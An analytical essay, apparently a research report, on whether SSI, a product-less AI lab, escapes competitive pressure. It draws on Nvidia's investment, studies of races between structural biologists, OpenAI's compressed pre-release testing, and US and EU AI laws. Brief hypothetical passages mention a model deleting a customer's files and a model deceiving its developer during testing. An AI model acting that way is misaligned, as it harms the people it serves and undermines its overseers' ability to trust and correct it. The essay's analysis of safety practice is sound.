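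SSI's position looked better by October 2026. The $3 billion would have paid for six or seven months of OpenAI's experiments at the rate Patel cited. The Economist's total of $8 billion, which includes Nvidia's reported investment, would pay for 16 to 19 months. The actual period is shorter, because OpenAI's research spending has very probably risen since then and SSI has already spent some of the money.

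### Nvidia as supplier and investor

On 27 July 2026, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Nvidia announced a long-term partnership. Nvidia invested in SSI, which will get access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of AI hardware. The companies expect this to expand SSI's computing power about tenfold. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to reach that level within 12 months.

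It's hard to say how far this will close the gap, because SSI hasn't disclosed how much computing power it started with. Its rivals are growing too. If their computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for a takeoff period, it would quadruple over the same year, and SSI's tenfold increase would improve its relative position by a factor of 2.5.

The $5 billion figure for Nvidia's investment is uncertain. CNA's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* relies on one person briefed on the deal, and Bloomberg had reported an amount earlier. Later articles may depend on the same few people. Two people briefed on the matter said the deal came together within weeks.

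SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is also an investor in SSI. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) points out that SSI is therefore one of the few companies backed by both Nvidia and Alphabet, which supply rival chips.

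Nvidia entered the partnership after getting what the announcement calls "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. SSI therefore seems to have obtained chips by showing promising results in private, without a product or even a publication. Nothing public suggests that SSI rushed its work to have something to show, but it may have to show progress again to get another large increase in computing power.

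Nvidia could come to pressure SSI the way customers pressure other labs. In one way it has more power than they do, because SSI's plans for growth now depend heavily on this one supplier, while a company with millions of customers can disappoint a few of them without much harm. Nvidia could deliver chips late, favour other buyers, or decline to invest again. Globes expects SSI to repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. If this speculation is right, Nvidia will gain from SSI training larger systems even if its shares in SSI never make money.

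Customers want better models soon, but a chip maker has different interests. Nvidia earns the same from a chip that runs safety tests as from one that trains a more powerful system. It doesn't need SSI to come first, because it sells to SSI's rivals. It has also invested in Thinking Machines Lab, and it announced that under the deal the two companies will deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. The Decoder suggests that Nvidia made the SSI deal partly to fend off Google as a chip supplier. Nvidia achieved much of that when SSI agreed to use its hardware, whatever SSI does with the chips.

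As a shareholder, Nvidia has a reason to want SSI to move quickly, because its stake will be worth more if SSI builds something valuable before others do. But Globes reports speculation that SSI's method could reduce the number of processors AI companies need to buy. If that were true, SSI's success could hurt Nvidia's main business, and Nvidia might not want it to come quickly.

For now, Nvidia probably puts less day-to-day pressure on SSI than customers would. Nvidia has already committed its money, and SSI has Google as an alternative supplier. The announcement says the partnership will "rapidly accelerate" SSI's growth, but it mentions no deadlines or product releases. If the unpublished terms require SSI to reach agreed milestones before Nvidia delivers more chips, SSI may feel nearly as hurried as a company with a release schedule.

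### How far a different idea can replace chips and staff

A lab with a new idea may not need the most chips or the largest staff. In support of this, Sutskever told Patel that researchers built AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the current era of AI, with two graphics processors. He also said that no experiment in the original work on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. He thinks that about two of today's processors could do the work of those 64.

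He also said there are now more AI companies than ideas. When companies all scale up the same kind of system, the one with the most computing power has a big advantage. A lab that tries something else can avoid that contest for a while. It may also keep its staff more easily, because a researcher who wants to work on the lab's idea can't do that anywhere else.

SSI's record gives this some support. It has a small staff and has published no research, yet it has attracted billions of dollars and two major chip suppliers. But few labs could do the same, because few have a founder with Sutskever's reputation. Nvidia's patience is also largely untested, since the partnership is only a few months old.

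Patel made a good objection to the history. The transformer became the standard design only after other researchers had tested it with more and more computing power and found that it kept working. Sutskever agreed. A list of famous successes also leaves out the ideas that looked good on a few chips and failed on thousands, and a lab with 50 ideas doesn't know in advance which ones will fail at that scale.

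In November 2025, Sutskever said that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and everyone else that its approach was right. Eight months later, when he announced the deal with Nvidia, he said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". The two statements are consistent, because he had told Patel that building the best possible system takes more computing power than proving an idea. They suggest that a small lab has the least need to compete for chips while its experiments are small. It needs many more chips when it starts to build a powerful system, which is also when careful testing matters most.

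Sutskever expects AI companies to converge eventually on the same technical approach, and he told Patel that computing power then becomes one of the main differences between them. If he is right on both points, SSI's idea gives it some time outside the competition for chips, but it could have to join that competition before the race ends.

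## Races in science and government where nothing was sold

Most of the evidence so far comes from models or from companies that already have customers, so it doesn't show how people behave in a real race with no sales at stake. Academic science provides better evidence, because scientists have long competed to make discoveries first and usually give the results away.

Scientists get credit for their discoveries, and that credit has some connection with money. Ryan Hill, who studies the incentives behind scientific research, explains in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped* that he needs recognition for new discoveries to earn credit he can turn into a salary. But a university researcher, like an AI lab without products, has no customers to lose if another group does better work, and works now for a reward that comes later.

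Tiokhin, a researcher quoted in *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021), says that rewarding whoever comes first has benefits but may tempt scientists to cut corners. Hill and his colleague Carolyn Stein have measured whether it does.

### Racing to publish a protein's shape

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Teams tend to keep their work secret until they publish, so they often don't know whether anyone else is working on the same protein.

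In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who has started a project decides how many months, m, to spend on it. More time gives better work but also gives a rival more time to publish first. With the notation slightly changed, the scientist chooses m to maximise

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πF + (1 − π)S]

P is the project's potential, meaning the attention a perfect answer would attract. Q(m) is the quality of the work, which rises with time but more and more slowly. r is a discount rate, and π is the probability that the scientist finishes first. F and S are the shares of the project's value that go to the first and second to finish.

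A project's potential multiplies everything in the formula, so by itself it doesn't change how long the scientist should work. But more teams try to start a project with high potential, which makes each team more likely to have a competitor, and they all publish sooner. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their lowest-quality work on the projects with the most potential.

Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit the protein structures they have solved. To solve one, a team usually grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them, and adjusts a model until it fits the resulting data. The archive records when the team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure. Hill and Stein use the time between the two dates to measure how long the team worked, though this leaves out growing the crystals,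 which can be the longest step.

The archive also scores each structure's quality, which is rare in science. Hill and Stein combined three scores that don't depend on whether the protein is interesting: the resolution of the X-ray data, how well the model fits data the team set aside for checking, and how many of the protein's bonds have implausible angles.

To measure potential, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only what a researcher could have known beforehand, such as the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They counted a project as part of a race if a second team deposited the same or a very similar structure before the first team's became public.

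Their main sample has 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race, though the chance was still only about 10 per cent. Projects typically took a little under two years. Teams finished the high-potential ones two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

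Hill and Stein controlled for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, in case important proteins are harder to solve. The drop in quality shrank by only about a tenth. They also compared projects by the same lead researcher, in case careless scientists choose fashionable projects, and most of the drop remained.

The most direct test is less convincing. Projects that were in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein attribute the similar quality to a poor measure of competition, since scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and the archive shows only the rivals who nearly finished. They therefore used the fact that human proteins attract more competition than those of other species. They estimate that the resulting 3.3-percentage-point rise in the chance of a race shortens a project by about two months and lowers its quality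 by 0.2 standard deviations. These effects are large for such a small rise, and the estimates are valid only if human proteins don't differ in some other way that affects quality.

### Groups with less reason to be first

About a fifth of the structures came from structural genomics groups, which were publicly funded to solve a wide variety of proteins and release the results. They published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other teams, so they had much less reason to care who came first.

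They were also faster, by more than a year on average. Hill and Stein think this is partly because these groups often deposited a structure without writing a paper, while other scientists usually waited until they had a draft. These groups' proteins also tended to be smaller and simpler. The comparison can therefore show how each kind of team changed its behaviour when a protein was important, but it can't show that people outside a race take longer overall.

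The structural genomics groups spent nearly two months longer on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, while other teams spent two and a half months less. Both did lower-quality work on high-potential proteins, but the drop was only about 0.3 standard deviations in the structural genomics groups. Hill and Stein attribute the other teams' additional drop, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this a conservative estimate because the structural genomics groups may also have cared a little about being first. On the lowest-potential proteins, the two kinds of team did work of about the same quality.

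This comparison is better evidence about the effect of giving up the prize than about the effect of giving up customers. Some of the other teams worked in industry, but most academic scientists had nothing to sell, and they rushed anyway. The groups that rushed less had given up much of their interest in being first. One of them, the Structural Genomics Consortium, describes itself as less influenced by "personal, institutional or commercial gain". SSI's founders claim much less, mentioning only short-term commercial pressure.

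The two kinds of team may differ in ways that no archive records, so Hill and Stein also ran an experiment. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. A randomly chosen group was told that another team was very probably working on the same thing, and the rest were told that this was unlikely. Among the 309 who answered, those with a probable rival expected to spend 11 months on the project, and the others expected to spend 17.

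The effect on checking was much smaller. Hill and Stein asked the scientists whether they would take six precautions before submitting the work, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their code. Scientists with a likely rival scored 3.4 per cent lower overall. Their willingness to repeat the main experiments or run further ones fell more, by 5 to 10 per cent. Surveys in other fields, from ecology to optics, gave broadly similar results. These scientists were describing what they would do, and may not have wanted to admit to skipping checks. But people may also be able to work much faster without giving up their most important precautions, perhaps by working longer hours or dropping other projects.

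Applying the size of these effects to AI labs would be a mistake, because a flawed protein structure is different from a safety failure. An imprecise structure can still cause harm, since designing a drug usually requires a fairly precise one, and over a third of the competitive teams' structures fell short of a common resolution threshold. But other scientists can solve the protein again. Hill and Stein find that later work recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, with the first improvement taking 3.1 years on average. They estimate that repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

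There may be no second try after a disaster with superintelligence. That makes rushing worse, but it also gives AI researchers a stronger reason not to rush than biologists have, since hurried work on a protein doesn't put the biologist's life at risk. But the biologists rushed even though their scores are public and colleagues could see them. Outsiders can't see SSI's safety margin, so cutting it would do less immediate damage to the company's reputation.

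### How much second place keeps

Most race models assume that the winner takes nearly everything. In a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured what the loser keeps. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which both teams had finished their work before either structure became public. The second team in each race was "scooped", as scientists put it, too late to change its plans.

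Scooped papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners' papers, or 44 per cent of the pair's total. They were almost as likely to be published, though nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. Scientists therefore rush even when finishing second still brings substantial recognition.

One reason may be that scientists don't know how much being first is worth. The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed guessed that if they were scooped they would get 59 per cent fewer citations than the winner, almost three times the real gap. They also put their chance of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it at 27 per cent, while data from the archive suggest 3 per cent.

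The model of how long to work shows how much these beliefs could matter. In a made-up example, a scientist has a 50 per cent chance of having a rival, who is equally likely to start at any time from a year before the scientist to a year after. If both would otherwise spend the same time on the project, working one more month lowers the scientist's chance of finishing first from 75 per cent to about 73. The table gives the resulting loss of expected credit, ignoring any loss in value from receiving the credit later.

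| Value of second place, compared with first | Credit lost by working one more month |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8% |
| 41%, as scientists expect | 1.4% |
| 79%, as in the citation data | 0.5% |

A scientist with the typical belief about second place would thus feel about three times as much pressure as the citation data justify. The fear is partly reasonable, because being scooped also affects later work. Scooped scientists' later work received 20 per cent fewer citations, or 34 per cent fewer if they were new to the field.

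AI labs could also overestimate or underestimate how much they would lose by coming second. Even if Sutskever is right that there will be no single winner, a rival that expects the first lab to take everything will still hurry. Labs will find it harder to correct such beliefs than biologists do, because biologists have thousands of past races to learn from.

Reputation also affects how much credit a team gets for coming second. A well-known team that beat an obscure one received 65 per cent of the pair's citations, but an obscure team that beat a well-known one received only 46 per cent, so the well-known team got more citations even when it lost. If AI works at all like this, a lab with a founder as well known as Sutskever would lose less credit by finishing second than an unknown lab would, though that would do little to reassure someone who fears what the winner's system will do.

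Structural biologists once ended races early by custom, since if one team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left it to finish the work. Hill and Stein point out that this removed the reason to rush at the stage where careful work most improves the result. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and biologists became secretive. It had also depended on teams sharing their progress, which SSI doesn't do. Some journals now try to make coming second less bad by promising to treat scooped papers the same as new ones, and a windfall clause would do much the same among AI companies.

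### OpenAI before it had products

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research lab and sold nothing in its first few years. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through a later lawsuit between Musk and the other founders, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court record.

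In this email, the competition is over control of how the technology turns out. Altman proposed that the technology should belong to the world through a non-profit, and he didn't mention customers. He reasoned that if AI was coming anyway, staying out of the race would only leave it to Google. This concern about who wins is very close to enmity in the Armstrong model.

Musk felt this more strongly. The Decoder concludes from the emails that worry about the dominance of Google and its lab DeepMind drove him from the start. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the lab won.

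Around the same time, he asked his co-founders to create a strong sense of urgency in the organisation and to achieve something significant within six to nine months to get the best researchers' attention. He guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That may be sensible advice for winning a race, but if every lab follows it, they will all hurry more than their real positions require, like the biologists who overestimated their chance of being scooped.

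OpenAI was competing for staff before it opened, even though its founders' draft announcement promised research free of any obligation to make money, a promise similar to SSI's later claim. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join, and proposed raising their pay. Brockman later wrote that each member of the founding team got an extra $100,000 a year.

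Sutskever, also a founder, answered Musk's call for urgency more calmly. He expected a respectable result within the time Musk wanted, but thought a result that changed the field would take longer. He also wrote that good ideas mattered more than huge amounts of computing power, a view he still partly holds at SSI. But he shared the fear behind the project. In September 2017, he and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI existed to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental tasks people can do. They agreed with Musk that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, and worried that Musk might too.

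In the same letter, as Internal Tech Emails shows, they admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years influence their decisions about control of the organisation. So even the leaders of a non-profit without customers could be thinking about future earnings. This makes the case a less clear example of a race without commercial motives than Altman's first email suggests, though it doesn't show that money made them race.

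The emails are also a biased sample. Altman was writing to a possible backer who already distrusted Google, so he had good reason to mention Google. Lawyers and OpenAI then helped decide which messages the public would see. OpenAI answered Musk's lawsuit by publishing emails in which he insisted that it raise "billions" to be relevant compared with Google (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business*). But people who later fell out expressed the fear of Google in private messages over more than two years, so it is hard to dismiss as something they invented for the court.

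The emails don't show anyone giving up safety to go faster. Altman wrote in June 2015 that safety should be a "first-class requirement", and OpenAI's early systems were probably too weak for shorter testing to have been very dangerous. The case is good evidence that fear of a rival can lead people to start a lab and hurry its work before it has any customers, but much weaker evidence about what that lab will do when it has a system that could cause a disaster.

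### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

Altman compared his proposed lab to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. That project also began largely from the fear that a rival would succeed first, in this case Germany. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested their first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August, although Japan wasn't close to building one either.

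The purpose of the atomic bomb project changed during the work. At first it was to avoid facing a Germany with the only atomic bomb. Later the bomb offered a way to end the war with Japan, and perhaps an advantage over the Soviet Union. The test took place the day before the Potsdam conference, where President Truman was to meet Stalin. Historians still disagree about how much each of these purposes mattered.

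Individual scientists had other reasons to continue. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its own effort to build a bomb. Hardly anyone followed him. He later said the reason his colleagues most often gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

The project's leaders did take risks with other people's safety. They didn't warn people living near the test site, who were exposed to radioactive fallout. But secrecy explains the lack of warning at least as well as haste does, and a country at war had reasons for secrecy and haste that an AI lab doesn't have.

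The case shows that researchers can hurry even without a rival. By the summer of 1945 no rival could finish first, but the scientists still worked towards a deadline. A lab like SSI could likewise keep hurrying if its competitors stopped, because its staff would still want to know whether their idea worked and its investors would still want a return.

Neither this case nor OpenAI's can show how often that happens. People remember both because the projects went ahead and succeeded. They are much less likely to remember a group that lost interest once its rival dropped out, or one that decided not to enter a race.

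## What selling products adds to the pressure, and what it holds back

People can clearly hurry without anything to sell, but having customers might make a lab hurry more. The best evidence that it does comes from OpenAI in the weeks before Sutskever left in spring 2024.

### A launch date set before the tests

GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework it had adopted the year before. Its leaders had already set a launch date in May. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers then squeezed their evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. One anonymous source told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

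OpenAI gave a milder account but didn't dispute the main facts. A member of its preparedness team said a week was enough to complete the tests, though he agreed that the timing had been tight and that this was "not the best way to do it". In April he had arranged a fallback with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

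The fallback meant that a bad test result could have changed what OpenAI launched, but under this plan it would still have launched something in May. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and no public evidence suggests that a longer test would have found a serious danger in it. The launch date reduced the safety margin, though this probably did little harm.

This is close to the strongest case for the view that having no customers protects safety work. A lab that sells nothing has no launch date for its testers to meet. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on the dangers of far more advanced AI, both resigned that May. Days after the launch, Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet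 shipping dates.

It is less clear whether OpenAI chose the date because of a rival. It announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which looks like competition for attention, but the timing is only circumstantial evidence.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had drastically cut its testing times. GPT-4 had been tested for six months, but testers had only days for the new model o3, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) says the report had eight sources, all OpenAI staff or outside testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester as saying that this was the time to be "more cautious, not less".

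A few days of testing may not be enough to find the worst problems. Some of GPT-4's risks emerged only after two months, according to TechBriefly.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI was skipping some demanding tests. The company had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as the development of biological weapons. These can involve training a model further on specialist data to see how dangerous a determined person could make it. OpenAI had reportedly done this only with older, weaker models. It also ran some tests on intermediate versions instead of the final model, which a former employee called bad practice.

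OpenAI replied that automated testing had made the company more efficient and that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework.

The point about automation is partly right. If a computer can do overnight what took people weeks, the fall in testing time from months to days exaggerates how much testing was lost. But automation doesn't explain why OpenAI would give only its older models the extra training used to test for dangerous abilities.

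These reports give the insulation view a rough before-and-after comparison. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so its six months of testing began before ChatGPT started the rush for customers. OpenAI tested o3 in the middle of that rush. The comparison is rough because OpenAI had tested several similar models by then, and its rivals had come closer both in the market and in the race for superintelligence. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI, which compete with it both for customers and to build superintelligence.

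Former employees don't agree on the cause either. Leike blamed products, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said the company was "recklessly racing to be the first" to build artificial general intelligence. If he is right, OpenAI's leaders would have been in a hurry even without ChatGPT. But Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that his only specific complaint in the article where he said this was about a product. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

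Both explanations could be true. A company could want its next model soon because it wants to be first, and a planned launch could then give its testers a deadline. A lab without products might still want to be first, but it would have no launch deadline, and it's easier to extend a test by two weeks when nobody has announced a launch.

OpenAI has since made changes that could reduce this pressure. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's approach to outside assessments of its models. OpenAI also works with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, on testing its safeguards. OpenAI describes this collaboration as ongoing and not tied to any individual launch, so a tight launch date should limit it less.

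In August 2026, OpenAI went further and delayed the models themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training on models it intended to release, and reports that the company's largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. A company with many customers can therefore sometimes put safety ahead of its next product. But OpenAI did this after a serious incident and a warning that its next model might have dangerous cyber abilities, so the delays are weak evidence of its routine practice. It's also unclear whether the few days reported for o3 are still typical.

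### Features, sales targets and good scores

Serving customers also takes staff and chips away from safety research, as reportedly happened with Sutskever's team at OpenAI. The loss may be greater than a budget shows. If a company moves its best engineer from testing to a feature that customers want and hires a replacement, the testing team stays the same size but may need a year to recover.

Sales targets probably add to the pressure. A company that has ordered data centres based on next year's expected sales has to make those sales, and delaying a model puts them at risk. But outsiders rarely see whether a particular target led a company to shorten a particular test.

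In his interview with Patel, Sutskever said that researchers planning a release want their model to score well on public tests, so they look for training that would help with those tests. He thinks they often do this without meaning to, and that it may partly explain why models do so well on tests but make basic mistakes in ordinary use. If he is right, competition for customers can make a model's scores a worse guide to what it will do. This would also be a safety problem if companies trained models to pass safety tests in the same way. A lab with no release to prepare for has less reason to train for tests, although it may want good scores to show investors.

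Selling access to a model also means that some customers may misuse it, a danger that an unreleased model mostly avoids. Nobody outside SSI can use its systems to plan an attack unless they steal them or SSI gives them access. Having no customers gives SSI this advantage even if it works quickly.

### What customers and outsiders can catch

A company with customers can lose them by selling an unsafe product, and this risk restrains labs in Han and colleagues' game. It's uncertain how well this works for AI. A business will probably cancel its subscription if a model deletes its files. But if the same model could help a stranger make a weapon, the business may never find out and would lose nothing directly. Customers are therefore likely to push for reliability and privacy, and much less likely to push for precautions against disasters that would mainly harm other people.

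Lawsuits can make AI companies pay for some of the harm they cause others, and a company with millions of users has more ways to cause such harm than a lab with none. But a lab without products can still be sued for negligence if its systems harm an outsider during a test. The threat of a lawsuit is also a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, which matter most. A $100 billion disaster would bankrupt nearly any AI company, so the company has no more to lose from a trillion-dollar one.

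A release can also bring in outside testers. A lab with no customers could invite them too, and might find this easier because testing wouldn't delay a launch, but it has less to gain. A seller uses outside tests partly to win the trust of buyers and regulators, while SSI already has the trust of the investors it needs and says very little to anyone else. Some outside tests, such as checking whether safeguards stop customers from misusing a model, would also have no purpose at SSI.

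Companies that release models often publish a *system card*, which describes the model and its safety tests. Even an incomplete card can help outsiders. Criticism of OpenAI's misuse tests relied partly on the company's safety report for o3-mini. The Decoder notes that the report gave the result of further biology training for the older GPT-4o but none for newer models. Outsiders could therefore see what was missing, but if SSI left out the same test, nobody outside the company would know.

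### Learning from systems in use

Patel gave Sutskever a broader argument for release. Patel couldn't think of another field of engineering in which people had made something safe mainly by thinking about how to do so. Planes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and it's harder to find a bug in the Linux operating system, mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He saw no reason for superhuman AI to be different.

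Public use can reveal faults that a lab's employees would take much longer to find. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault that appears once in a million conversations. If 50 employees each have 100 conversations a day with the model, they will see the fault once every 200 days on average. If the public has 10 million conversations a day, the fault will appear about ten times on the first day. A lab can run millions of automated tests, but someone has to think of what to test, and the public will try things that nobody at the lab thought of.

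Patel's argument works best when people survive the failures. Airlines learned from crashes that killed hundreds of people and could then fix the next plane. The prospect of learning from the first superintelligent system will not reassure someone who fears it could kill everyone. Besides experience, aviation also relies on engineers who test new aircraft before they carry passengers and independent investigators who examine crashes. The argument therefore supports releasing weaker systems first, while their mistakes are still small enough to correct, a step that SSI's original plan leaves out.

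Sutskever expects a gradual release even on a straight shot, which differs from a series of releases that starts with weak systems. If a lab gradually releases one very powerful system, the number of users grows slowly, but the first users already face everything the system can do.

Sutskever gave a reason to think that deployment will matter more for SSI than for other labs. He compared superintelligence to a superintelligent 15-year-old, eager but without much knowledge, who goes out to become a programmer or a doctor and learns by trial and error, rather than a finished mind that can already do every job. If SSI builds a system like that, lab tests would cover only what it is like before it learns a job. Much of what makes it dangerous or safe could develop after release, when SSI would have little experience of watching its systems at work in the world.

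SSI can learn from other companies' mistakes without selling anything, because customers and journalists publicise many of them, so it loses less by staying out of the market. But SSI hopes to find a different way for AI systems to learn, and it may learn little about such a system from the faults of today's language models.

Sutskever's growing support for releasing AI in stages rests partly on how he expects people to react. He told Patel that even most people who work on AI can't imagine what future AI will be like. As AI becomes more visibly powerful, he expects governments and the public to want to act. If so, a lab that keeps its most powerful system secret delays the reaction its own founder hopes for. But releasing the system could also speed up rivals.

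### Which laws reach a lab with no revenue

When the Financial Times published its report in April 2025, Kokotajlo complained that no law required AI companies to tell the public what their models could do. Three American states have since passed laws that partly address this. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow in January 2027. None of them sets a minimum testing time, so a company could still test a model for a week if its own published rules allowed it.

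The three laws use nearly the same definitions. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers.

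Outsiders don't know whether SSI has trained a model that big, but it could afford to. One of Nvidia's 2022 chips performs very roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, so 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. But if SSI found a way to train powerful AI with far less computing power, it might never count as a frontier developer.

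It almost certainly isn't a *large* one. Money from investors isn't revenue, and even if interest counted, $8 billion in the bank at 4 per cent would earn only $320 million a year. Nvidia and Alphabet have plenty of revenue, but a shareholder counts as an affiliate only if it controls the company. A lab that sold nothing would therefore qualify as large if Google owned it, but not if it were independent.

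The next table shows what this means for an independent lab that has trained a model above the threshold, has no revenue and keeps the model to itself. The New York details come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois details come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed.

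| Duty | Who has it | Does the lab have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | Large developers | No |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit (Illinois only, from 2028) | Large developers | No |
| Publish a basic report on each new model | All frontier developers, when they deploy it | Not until it deploys the model |
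| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Yes, but the laws set no fine for it |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes, but the laws set no fine for it |
| Let safety staff report dangers without punishment (California and Illinois) | All frontier developers | Yes |

The oddest gap is in the second row. Only companies with large revenues have to send summaries of the risks from internal use to a state, but it would learn the most from the summaries of a lab that never releases anything.

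The protection for safety staff may be the most useful rule for a lab like SSI, because employees are almost the only people who can see what the lab does. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that covered employees in California can sue a company that retaliates against them. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. At a company of 50 people, that could be nearly everyone or almost no one, depending on how the company divides the work.

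The revenue test could also let a lab going straight to superintelligence release it without publishing any assessment of catastrophic risk. Suppose SSI sold nothing until March 2028 and then released a superintelligent system that earned billions. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, SSI wouldn't become a large developer until January 2029. For the release, California would require only a basic report with items such as the release date, the languages the system supports and its intended uses. A company that had sold weaker models for years would have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment by the time it released the same system.

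Lawmakers used revenue because they wanted to spare small companies that are behind the frontier. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions, partly to make sure that "large" covers "well-resourced" developers. A lab with $8 billion from investors is well resourced by any ordinary standard, so California could close this gap, for example by counting money raised from investors or spent on computing power, though the Department can only recommend changes.

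The European Union's AI Act applies mainly when a developer has placed a model on the EU market or put a system into service there, regardless of revenue. Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, quotes a clause that exempts research, testing and development before that point. A lab that only experiments on its own models would therefore probably fall outside most of the Act.

It is harder to tell whether the Act applies when a developer uses a model internally for other work. Apollo Research argues that it could apply once a developer releases a system inside its own company, or once people use the system's output in the EU. A passage in the Act's introductory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts some models used for purely internal processes, but adds that models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most powerful ones, should "always" have to meet the relevant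 obligations. SSI has no known business in the EU, which makes it less likely that the Act applies to it now.

If SSI offered a powerful model to Europeans, even free of charge, it would have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, whatever its revenue. A lab going straight to superintelligence therefore postpones most of its duties in Europe until it releases something. It could postpone the heaviest of its duties in the three American states until the year after it starts making money.

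### Danger before any sale

Laws and company policies triggered by a model's release are based on the assumption that the main danger comes afterward. In May 2024, OpenAI listed testing models before release as the first of ten safety practices. A company that releases a model every few months has to test often to keep such a promise, but a lab that releases nothing for ten years could keep it without testing anything until the tenth year.

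By August 2026, OpenAI was warning that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Several of that year's serious AI incidents happened while companies were training or testing models, and didn't depend on selling them. A lab without products also trains and tests models, so it runs the same kinds of risk.

A lab that sells no products might run more of this risk than a seller does. A company that releases each model soon after finishing it keeps its most capable system to itself for only a few months. A lab on a straight shot could spend years running systems more powerful than anything the public has seen, with a small staff to watch them. The incident-reporting laws would help only in some cases. Incidents without injuries generally count only if the damage exceeds $1 billion or the model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe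 more likely. If a model caused $100 million of damage to another company during a test but injured nobody, the developer might not have to report it in any of the three states.

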